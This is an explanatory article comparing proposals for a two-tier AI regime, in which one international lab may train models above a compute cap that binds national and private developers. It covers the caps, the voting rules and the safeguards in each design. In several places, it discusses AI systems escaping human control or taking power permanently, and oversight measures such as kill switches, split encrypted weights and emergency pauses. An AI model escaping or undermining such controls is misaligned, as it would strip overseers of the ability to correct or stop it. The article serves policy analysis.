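# Two-tier AI regimes: one international frontier lab, with national and private developers capped below it

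## What a two-tier AI regime is

A two-tier AI regime is a proposed way of governing advanced AI in which a single international body, the joint lab, has the sole right to develop the most powerful systems, those above an agreed limit, or cap. Companies and national laboratories, the capped developers, may develop AI below the cap. The regime also gives the joint lab, its member states or a separate agency the authority to move the cap. No government has set up such a regime.

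The rule for adjusting the cap matters because AI methods improve so fast that a fixed cap may become ineffective within a year or two.

A two-tier regime is easy to confuse with a universal ban, a monopoly over all AI, or a licensing system. A universal ban also sets a cap, but nobody may develop AI above it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime of this kind, in which states prohibit all training above a threshold. A monopoly over all AI would have no lower tier, so the same body would build both spam filters and superhuman systems. Licensing would let several companies work at the frontier, provided each met a regulator's conditions.

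### Training runs, FLOP and chips

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. A training run sets these weights. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. This repeats over trillions of words on thousands of specialised chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, puts the usual length of a leading run at two to four months.

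A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.3 is one FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations in a training run, and anyone who knows the hardware can estimate it:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × duration × share of peak speed achieved

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each H100 can perform close to 10¹⁵ FLOP a second (a one followed by fifteen zeros). A rough estimate assumes that the run lasted 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and that the chips reached 40 per cent of their peak speed, the middle of the range that Erben and colleagues report. The total is then 16,384 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million × 0.4, or about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is close to the actual figure, which Erben and colleagues give as 4 × 10²⁵.

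The worry is about what a model can do, but caps are set in training compute partly because a developer can calculate a run's compute before starting it, while nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. More compute has also tended to produce more capable models, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. Compute is also easier to control than algorithms, which may matter even more. Inspectors can count chips and suppliers can refuse to sell them, whereas an algorithm can be sent by email. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found that most treaty proposals set their thresholds in training compute, and it cites earlier work describing compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".

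Barnett notes that a small number of factories produce virtually all high-end AI chips, and that a handful of suppliers provide the special memory and lithography machines those factories need. The data centres that house the chips are easy to spot. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, and the biggest sites are approaching a gigawatt of power.

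Some regulation already depends on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Developers may still exceed that threshold, so it is not a cap in the sense used here.

### Efficiency, inference, weights and distillation

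A model's capability depends on training methods and data as well as compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of compute produces. If a certain level of ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP this year and 10²⁵ next year, efficiency has risen tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives tenfold a year as its best guess, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold, but describes the evidence as shoddy. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. The cause hardly matters for a cap, because either way the same number of FLOP produces a stronger model.

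Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If training methods in 2028 are a hundred times as efficient as in 2026, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 amounts to 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, with 2026 as the base year. A cap written in plain FLOP would treat that run the same as a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026.

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model after training. The usual rule of thumb is two operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that makes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, or 8 × 10¹⁴ for a thousand-token answer, which one H100 at peak speed could produce in less than a second. The training run used as much compute as fifty billion such answers. Barnett argues that because training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips and running it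 only a few, enforcement becomes far harder if a regime fails to stop the training. Inference also complicates the count because newer models do better when they work through a problem at length before answering, which adds nothing to their training compute.

The weights are stored in a file. At two bytes each, 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, and Barnett puts the largest open models at about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file has the model without having paid to train it.

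Developers can also get much of a model's ability without its weights, through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97 per cent of the capability of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer weights and 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. A law capping everyone else at a tenth of BERT's training compute would have allowed DistilBERT. Rules for counting compute may not catch this. Erben and colleagues, advising on how to count compute under the EU's law, would include the operations a teacher performs while its student trains but leave out the teacher's own training.

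### Relative and absolute separation

A cap could separate the two tiers in two senses. Relative separation means the joint lab stays well ahead of the capped developers. Absolute separation means the capped developers stay below a fixed level of dangerous capability, however far ahead the joint lab is. The joint lab could stay well ahead even if the capped developers passed that level.

Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP and never moves. The joint lab starts with a run of 10²⁶ and increases its training compute fivefold a year, which, as Epoch AI reports, is how fast the frontier has grown since 2020. Algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year for everybody. And suppose that a model becomes able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon at 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, counted from the starting year. (That number is invented; nobody knows where such a line lies.)

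| | Joint lab's effective compute | Capped developer's effective compute | Joint lab's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10 times |
| After one year | 5 × 10²⁷ | 10²⁶ | 50 times |
| After two years | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 10²⁷ | 250 times |

The joint lab's lead grows from tenfold to 250-fold, so relative separation gets stronger every year. Absolute separation fails after two years, when a capped developer trains a model at the dangerous level without breaking any rule. That date depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If efficiency only doubles each year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the capped developer needs more than six and a half years to reach that level. If efficiency rises fiftyfold a year, the top of the range, it needs about fourteen months.

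Failing to keep a dangerous capability from the lower tier matters a great deal for a hazard like a biological weapon, which is no less deadly because a better model exists in a guarded building elsewhere. But a joint lab that reached the capability a year before anyone else could spend that year developing vaccines or repairing vulnerable software, so the capability might do less harm by the time the lower tier reached it. This benefit depends on defences keeping up, and it is a different goal from keeping the capability out of everyone else's hands.

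To keep absolute separation in the example, the authority that controls the cap would have to lower it as fast as efficiency rises, from 10²⁵ FLOP to 10²⁴ after one year and 10²³ after two. Each step would outlaw training runs that were legal the year before. Lower caps would also make cheating easier, since a hundred H100s could perform 10²³ FLOP in about a month. If efficiency kept rising, Barnett writes, a single consumer chip would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and governing AI through compute would probably stop being feasible.

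### The position in December 2026

No developer is capped at present, so the gaps between developers reflect unrestricted competition. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index on 3 December. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models with a score of 368. The best open-weight model (whose weights anybody can download) was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337, a score that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

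Other measurements also put open-weight models months behind. Epoch AI's tracker, *Open-weight models*, gave an average lag of four months in May 2026. For skill at cyberattack and defence, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months, while the British government's AI institute found four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). All of these are lags behind models that the public can use. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the lag behind the best existing model longer.

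Progress at the frontier has sped up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

No treaty caps AI development. A 2025 survey by Scholefield and colleagues found that many international initiatives rested on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The closest thing to a cap now under discussion is also voluntary. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each lab adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the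 frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response of 4 December, published the company's loss curve and set out the advantages and drawbacks of using loss as a measure. Under Pachocki's proposal every lab would face the same limits, with no joint lab above them.

### Where the idea came from

American officials proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities as early as 1946. For AI, the separate parts of the two-tier idea appeared within a few months of one another in 2023. In April, the *Financial Times* published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* by Ian Hogarth (2023), a technology investor who held a small stake in Anthropic and refused to put more money into the race. Hogarth asked for a plan to turn the leading companies into a "Cern-like organisation", after the particle physics laboratory that European states run together. He was proposing an upper tier, but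 did not specify what everybody else might do.

The idea of the lower tier came from OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold" would need to answer to an international authority. This would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and could demand audits and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects could work below a significant threshold without licences or audits. The three also suggested that major governments could either set up a project that many existing efforts would join or agree to limit how fast capability may grow each year. They did not give the joint project exclusive rights. Their authority would have inspected several frontier developers, which is closer to licensing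 than to a joint lab.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) combined all three rules in one proposal. A single secure institution would have the exclusive right to train advanced models, and a moratorium would stop everyone else from training above a compute threshold. Developers would remain free to build narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks. The paper suggested a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, to be lowered as algorithms improved. It left aside whether states would agree to the plan.

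Several other designs followed. In January 2026 Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the earlier 10²⁴, and would let the project change the cap and approve outside runs above it. Both caps make some sense given the hardware of their time. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the largest data centre now known could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour and 10²⁷ in under three weeks. But methods also improved between the two proposals. If Epoch AI's guess of a tenfold improvement a year holds for the whole period, the newer cap allows more than a hundred thousand times as much effective compute as the older one. Raising the cap as the frontier advances may preserve a joint lab's lead, but it would not hold everyone else below a fixed level of capability.

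## The main proposals and how they differ

At least seven published designs would let one international lab exceed a limit that binds everyone else. They differ widely on who belongs to the joint lab, what it alone may do, what others may still do, where the cap lies, and what members get in return. The lowest cap would let a company run a hundred H100 chips for about a month, and the highest would let it run a million.

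Two of the designs start with the United States and a few allies, while the others call for a wider treaty, as MAGIC did in 2023.

### Designs for a worldwide treaty

Any state could join MAGIC, the proposal for a sole facility with a moratorium everywhere else. Hausenloy and colleagues imagined that powerful states such as the United States and China might champion it with a first group of supporters, who would have to promise early and credibly to let everyone else in. Because openness and security conflict, they wanted broad participation in the moratorium but narrow participation in the research, so a small country could be a member without having any scientists in the laboratory.

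The facility would keep its sensitive systems off the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they broke their non-disclosure agreements. The lab would begin with models at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and try to build equally capable ones that it could prove safe. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to stronger models. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. It might therefore spend years at the level of GPT-4, even though it would be the only lab in the world allowed to go further.

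Hausenloy and colleagues proposed leaving narrow AI outside the lab unrestricted and setting two thresholds for general models. Above the lower one, a developer would report to its national government and submit to audits. The upper one is the cap, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and cloud-computing companies would have to block any run that exceeded it. A footnote describes the ban as applying "by default", which suggests there could be exceptions, but the paper has no procedure for granting one. They were fairly relaxed about weaker models because these "take supervised actions, not autonomous ones", a judgement they made about the models of 2023.

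Members would share whatever the lab produced. The first results would probably be scientific, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. If the lab later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the profits from automating much of the economy. Hausenloy and colleagues called for an equitable division but gave no formula for it, and they proposed no voting rule. Countries that stayed out, or signed and then cheated, would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them.

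A treaty can also cap the joint lab itself. Scholefield and colleagues describe Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, which would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP. The laboratory's own limit would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 250 times the limit for everyone else. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so under the treaty even the laboratory could not have trained it. The laboratory would build advanced models and study alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

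The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024), sorts AI by risk instead of compute. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, and higher-risk AI would need a licence under common safety standards. Only an international joint lab could develop or run very high-risk AI, so members might be able to send these systems questions but could never host a copy. Nobody could develop AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed.

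A limit based on risk addresses the danger directly, but someone has to judge how risky a system will be before it exists. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and a way to settle disputes. A company that disliked its risk classification could dispute it much more easily than it could dispute a FLOP count.

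Bilge and Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote MAGIC, later wrote *A Narrow Path* (2024) with Dave Kasten and James Newport for the campaign group ControlAI. It places its joint lab, GUARD, in the middle of a sequence. Governments would first pass laws strong enough to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people) for 20 years. They would then create international institutions, including GUARD, to keep rivalry between states and rogue developers from undermining these measures. Only after that would scientists lay the foundations for transformative AI under human control, so states would get stability first and the benefits of advanced AI much later.

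Companies outside GUARD would need licences for models over a certain size. They would also face a rule, absent from MAGIC, that no AI system may improve other AI systems. *A Narrow Path* narrowed this rule to "found systems", meaning software produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a programmer. One reader asked whether that still covered nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT. It seems to, because developers set a model's weights by optimisation.

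Another reader suggested that GUARD fund itself as companies do, by selling shares and access to its models. The two allied designs are much closer to this approach.

### A partnership of allies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, rejects worldwide membership. Belfield argues that a joint project between the United States and China is "neither feasible nor desirable" because advanced AI has military uses and the risk of espionage would be very high. The paper instead proposes a partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European allies, such as the Netherlands and France. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would also be members.

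The model is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allies and a private contractor. Countries joined the programme at one of three levels, which reflected how much they paid, how much technology they received and how soon they got access. Belfield admits the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

Belfield considered several voting systems: unanimity, one vote for each state, and votes in proportion to contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. All of them risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so the United States would probably make the decisions. The allies would have a right to hear about decisions and comment on them, but their real power would be the ability to leave. In return for money, chips and talent, the allies would get access to the partnership's models, either over the internet or through licensed organisations that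 held copies of the weights. The United States would have the greatest access and the largest benefits.

The partnership would gradually become the main frontier developer. In an initial pilot, members would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a data centre and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would repeat this on a larger scale with each new generation, roughly every one to two years. The partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects only in the fourth of Belfield's five phases.

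Under the partnership, no law would forbid a company to train a frontier model. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps for a time to nobody else. When the partnership moved on to the next generation, the old chips could go to licensed organisations in member countries. A company that stayed outside could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's. In effect, the cap is whatever a developer can do with older hardware. It rises with each new generation of chips, so the partnership would keep a lead over other developers without setting a fixed limit on how capable their models become.

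The fifth phase concerns adversaries, above all China, which would stay outside the partnership. Export controls would continue to limit their access to advanced chips, whether or not they agreed. To reassure them, Belfield suggests that the partnership could send them redacted safety assessments, tell them when a large training run was about to start, and perhaps open its own site to inspection, as nuclear powers have done under arms control treaties. The inspectors would check that the allies were not preparing something threatening, whereas most proposals for AI inspection aim to catch anyone training a model above the cap.

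Belfield compares the partnership with a purely private project and a purely national one on seven criteria. The partnership ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's January 2026 note, by the philosopher William MacAskill, has the most detailed terms and ends with a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill presents it as tentative work in progress, does not currently plan to pursue this line of research, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He models his proposal on Intelsat, which governments founded in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can.

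The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, while the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. China, Taiwan and all other countries could buy in later, as could companies worth more than $1 trillion.

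Votes are allocated by equity, of which the United States has 52 per cent and the other eight founders have 15 per cent between them. Later members can buy 23 per cent in stages. The last 10 per cent is for countries "in good standing", with half divided equally and half by population. Companies may own shares but may not vote.

Most matters need only a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether to release its weights, need two-thirds. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 per cent, which is just enough. But if companies bought the whole 23 per cent and their shares carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, and could make major decisions alone. MacAskill's main proposal would prevent this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds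 of the founders. The draft treaty omits that condition, perhaps by oversight.

A member may train a model above the cap of 10²⁷ FLOP only with the organisation's approval and under oversight to verify that the member is not giving the model the ability to "meaningfully automate AI R&D". This is looser than the summary near the start of the note, in which members ban all frontier training outside the project. The restriction targets the same ability as the rule in *A Narrow Path* against AI that improves other AI, but it applies only above the cap, so a company that automated AI research with less than 10²⁷ FLOP would break no rule.

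The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks it worthwhile because the developer would be far enough ahead of its competitors to slow down, or stop for a few months, at the most dangerous points. MAGIC's lab would instead start by making existing capabilities safe.

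A country that does not join can still be in good standing, provided that it has not trained a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and has not committed cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It then receives:

- a fraction of the profits;
- the chance to buy access to models that the project makes available;
- the right to trade in products that AI develops;
- a commitment not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or to persecute people on its own soil;
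- a fair share of newly valuable resources.

Countries that are not in good standing get none of this, and members cut them out of all AI-related trade.

Members get the same benefits, plus profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips, which MacAskill defines as H100s or better. The chips may matter more than the profits. A non-member in good standing could legally train a model with just under 10²⁷ FLOP, but that takes about a million H100s running for a month, and the draft reserves H100s for members. Unless the country made its own advanced chips or already had plenty, its practical limit would be far below the legal one. The regime would then have three tiers: the project, members with chips, and non-members without them.

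### Who could stop the joint lab

Any plan to give one body control of the most powerful AI has to address the risk that this body, or whichever state dominates it, will abuse its position. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes a Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy centred on this problem. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. Nobody outside this system could build or run AI above certain capability thresholds, which would change over time. Decision-making would at first resemble that of the European Coal and Steel Community, through which France, West Germany and four neighbours pooled control of their coal and steel industries in the 1950s.

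The organisation could halt dangerous work by cutting off access to its computers and models. Individual states could also halt it, using measures that range from collective off-switches to, in extreme cases, intervention by one state acting alone. The arrangement is meant to give members fairer access to the benefits of AI while keeping their power to stop the institution that provides them. Letting one state intervene alone is drastic, since it could do so by mistake or for its own advantage.

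MacAskill gives similar powers to a smaller group. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures are meant mainly to guard against the United States trying to seize the project once AGI exists.

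Allies in Belfield's proposal would have much weaker protection. The data centres would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies. An ally could threaten to withdraw its money and talent or to hold back chips, and these threats would be effective while the partnership was still growing. But once the partnership had built the system everyone was worried about, an ally that left would lose access to the machines and the weights. MAGIC would avoid this by putting its facility in a neutral country, possibly Singapore, although the host country would then have an advantage.

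### How high the caps are

Three of the seven designs (Bilge's treaty, MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI) use a specific number of FLOP to define what is reserved for the joint lab. The highest of these thresholds is ten thousand times the lowest. For scale, Belfield puts GPT-2, from 2019, at 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, GPT-3 at 3 × 10²³ and GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵.

Bilge's cap of 10²³ FLOP would have kept GPT-3 out of the lower tier. MAGIC's cap of 10²⁴ would have allowed GPT-3 but not GPT-4. MacAskill's cap would allow a training run fifty times as large as GPT-4's. Such a run would cost about $1 billion by Belfield's 2024 projections. MacAskill's cap would leave room for a large private industry, and few companies could afford to reach it.

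A design with a joint lab isn't necessarily stricter than one without. Miotti and Akash Wasil also drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, whose main provision bans AI development above a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues give that threshold as 10²¹ FLOP, about half the compute used to train GPT-2.

### The designs side by side

| Design | Who belongs | What only the joint lab may do | What others may do | Cap | What members get |
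|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state | Train advanced general models | Build narrow AI and smaller general models | 10²⁴ FLOP, with no procedure for waivers | A share of scientific results and profits |
| Bilge's treaty | States that sign | Train between the two limits | Train below the lower limit | 10²³ FLOP; nobody may pass 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Joint research on safety and alignment |
| Framework Convention | States worldwide | Develop and run very high-risk AI | Develop low-risk AI freely and higher-risk AI under licence | A level of risk; nobody may build extreme-risk AI until it is safe | Joint research and common standards |
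| GUARD | States worldwide | Pursue advanced AI without competitors | Build AI under licence | Model size; nobody may build superintelligence for 20 years | Stability, then AI under human control |
| Belfield's partnership | The US, its allies and companies | Buy the newest chips, at least for a time | Train on older chips or adapt the partnership's models | None in law | Access to the models, with the US first |
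| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others may buy in | Train above the cap without outside approval | Train below the cap, or above it with approval | 10²⁷ FLOP, with waivers | Profits, votes and frontier chips |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | States acting jointly | Build and run the most capable AI | Build and run AI below the thresholds | Capabilities, with thresholds that change | Fairer access and the power to intervene |

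The most important differences are whether a design is universal or a club, and whether its cap is absolute or allows waivers. In a universal design, every state that accepts the cap can also have a share in the frontier lab. Belfield's partnership is a club that would put China in the lower tier without its agreement. Intelsat for AGI falls between the two. Any country may apply to join, but the later members' combined equity must be less than half that of the United States.

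The strictest caps allow no exceptions. Under Bilge's treaty, not even the joint lab may cross the upper limit. MacAskill's draft allows exceptions to its cap, and its voting rules determine who can grant them. The draft lists the major decisions that need two-thirds of the vote. Approving an outside training run is not on the list, but it might count as enforcing the organisation's agreements, which is. If it does not, approval needs only a simple majority, which the United States holds by itself. The United States could then approve an American company's run above 10²⁷ FLOP and refuse a Chinese company's, even if every other member opposed both decisions.

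## The argument for two tiers and its main objections

A regime that forbids everyone to build something and then lets one body build it needs a good reason. The designs each give parts of that reason, which together make an argument with four premises:

1. The gravest dangers of AI lie above some level that people can identify in advance.
2. A single developer above that level can slow down without losing a race.
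3. Competition below that level brings benefits that a monopoly over all AI would lose.
4. Governments can hold the boundary for long enough to matter.

If all four are true, a joint lab is better than open competition, in which nobody can risk slowing down, and better than a monopoly over all AI development. To show that it is also better than a universal ban, supporters need a further reason for anyone to build AI above the cap, such as the benefits of more powerful AI or the fear that somebody else will build it first.

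### Where the danger begins

The proposals that specify a level for the cap set it differently. MacAskill's cap is a thousand times as high as MAGIC's, apparently because the two proposals are meant to address different dangers. MAGIC would stop other developers from going much beyond the models of 2023, while MacAskill is mainly worried about AI that can automate AI research.

Training above some scale may well be dangerous, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that nobody knows what scale would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, adds that new abilities can surprise even a model's developers, and that future improvements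 may come in jumps.

This matters less for the joint lab than for everyone else, because the joint lab can increase compute in small steps and test its models at each one. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a report to the project's leaders every time effective compute grows by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. The first cap for other developers would be a guess, though whoever sets it could later adjust it based on what the joint lab finds.

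Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the harms people might do with AI as a tool, such as engineered pandemics, mass surveillance or wars. They worry most about systems capable enough to take power from people permanently. A joint lab makes most sense as a response to that second danger, since a model well below the cap might already help someone make a weapon.

### The dilemma of the exemption

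Critics of an exemption for a joint lab argue that this uncertainty creates a dilemma. If the cap is so low that crossing it is certainly harmless, states will want to cross it for important projects of their own. If it is high enough to leave room for those projects, nobody, including the joint lab, can be sure that crossing it is safe. An AI system that escapes human control is equally dangerous whether an international organisation, OpenAI or the American military built it.

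Critics also argue that people may accept a rule with no exceptions because the reason for it is simple. They think it is much harder to convince a country that, because a technology could kill everyone, an organisation the country does not control should build it.

A low cap is less of a problem than it looks, because states could take many of their projects to the joint lab. A government that wanted a powerful model for drug discovery, for example, could ask the lab to build one. This would not work for weapons. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* proposes a "CERN for AI" that would develop AI for civilian uses, and it is hard to imagine any army designing secret weapons alongside foreign colleagues. Armed forces would therefore still want exceptions to the cap, and the most powerful states would be the hardest to refuse.

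The best reply to the problem with a high cap is that the same level can carry different risks depending on who reaches it. A joint lab might guard its models better than a company does, move more slowly and be more willing to stop. Brundage, an AI policy researcher, would have the lab build highly secure chips and data centres before its members pool their work on capabilities, because otherwise reckless groups would probably steal the results. The lab could also bring together people who now work for competitors. Brundage notes that the best security engineer and the best safety engineer each help only one project, which may not be the most advanced one.

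Hastings-Woodhouse describes how such a project could stop itself. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the developers would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe. A board of technical experts would have legal authority to block the training of new models, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe. She designed these measures for a project run by the American government, but an international one could adopt most of them.

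Having only one developer above the cap also reduces the number of chances for something to go wrong. Suppose that five companies cross the line, and that each has an independent one-in-ten chance of losing control of what it builds. The chance that at least one of them does is 41 per cent. If only a joint lab crosses, the chance is 10 per cent even if the lab is no more careful than the companies, and 5 per cent if it halves the risk. But if each company has a nine-in-ten chance of losing control, a joint lab that halves the risk still has a 45 per cent chance of disaster. (These numbers are invented. Companies that use similar methods would also tend to fail in similar ways, so five attempts may be less risky than the calculation suggests.)

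The reply is therefore convincing to someone who thinks the danger is serious but manageable, but not to someone who thinks any attempt would probably end in disaster. Scher and colleagues are much closer to the second view. They argue that nobody knows how to make advanced AI share human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". A board can veto a training run only if it recognises the danger in time. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a government should centralise AI development, but warns that a careless project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does.

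### Whether a lead removes the pressure to hurry

Brundage explains most clearly why a single leader could be safer. A project far ahead of the others can "take its time on safety when needed", and a small competitor could not catch up even by ignoring safety completely. MacAskill, in the Forethought note, wants the chance to pause for a few months mainly because of a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, making progress extremely fast.

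Without a cap, a lead does not last long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries stopped together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

A cap could give the joint lab longer. In the earlier example, the joint lab has fifty times as much effective compute as a capped developer after one year. Suppose it then stops training, while the cap stays where it is and methods continue to improve tenfold a year. A capped developer would match the joint lab's model after about 20 months. That would take one year if methods improved fiftyfold a year, and more than five and a half years if they only doubled each year. Even at the fastest of these rates, the joint lab would have time for the kind of pause MacAskill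 wants.

But the international lab might not choose to stop even if it could. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends how governments should handle superintelligence, predicts that whoever wins the present race will have little lead and will not slow down unilaterally to reduce the risk. A cap on other developers would give the lab a lead, but it would not make the lab cautious.

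Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario, lists several reasons to hurry besides competitors in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The agreement might collapse, as arms control agreements often do. Russia suspended its participation in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted only about two years. A state might also have hidden some of its chips. Training gets cheaper every year, so dangerous models might eventually need only computers that a university can afford. And AI might help prevent other disasters, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, so a long delay also carries risks.

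Alexander was writing about a different kind of agreement, but a joint lab would face all of these pressures. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reply citing the scenario team's modelling gave a chance of around 10 per cent that a secret project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040, and more like 50 per cent that the agreement would dissolve or seriously weaken by then. If a joint lab faced similar odds, a split among its members would be a greater threat than a secret rival, and the prospect of losing its authority could be a strong reason to finish early.

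The expense would add to the pressure, because members would want results for their money. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue, and his project would pay for even larger ones. A joint lab run by allies would also be racing any outside country that rejected the cap, above all China. MacAskill recognises this danger, and lists the lower chance of including China as a disadvantage of his project compared with one led by the United Nations.

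The international lab's lead over capped developers would remove the fear that a careless competitor might build more advanced AI first, which makes pauses of a few months plausible. A pause of many years would also require members to remain patient and the agreement to survive changes of government.

### What competition below the cap is worth

The proposals offer little evidence that competition below the cap would bring benefits that a total monopoly would not. MacAskill lists reduced innovation, along with the concentration and abuse of power, as a possible drawback of centralising development, but does not estimate how much innovation would be lost. Competing companies would presumably offer lower prices and a wider range of products than a single supplier. But Brundage's joint lab would distribute distilled versions of its models around the world, so a monopoly could still share the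 benefits of AI.

The argument about power seems stronger than the one about innovation. If every hospital, newspaper and government ministry depended on the same organisation for all its AI, that organisation could do great harm by withdrawing its models or secretly changing how they behaved. Capped developers would give people an alternative, although their systems would be weaker.

These benefits are an argument against a monopoly but not against a universal ban, because a ban can also allow competition below the line. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep using existing AI and would explicitly exempt specific applications such as self-driving cars.

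Competition also makes the cap harder to maintain. Capped developers would have a strong incentive to get more capability from each FLOP, since they could not buy more compute to get past the cap. The more they succeeded, the sooner they could build dangerous systems under the cap. A two-tier regime could restrict their research, as *A Narrow Path* would by forbidding AI systems to improve other AI systems, but this would give up some of the innovation that makes competition worth keeping.

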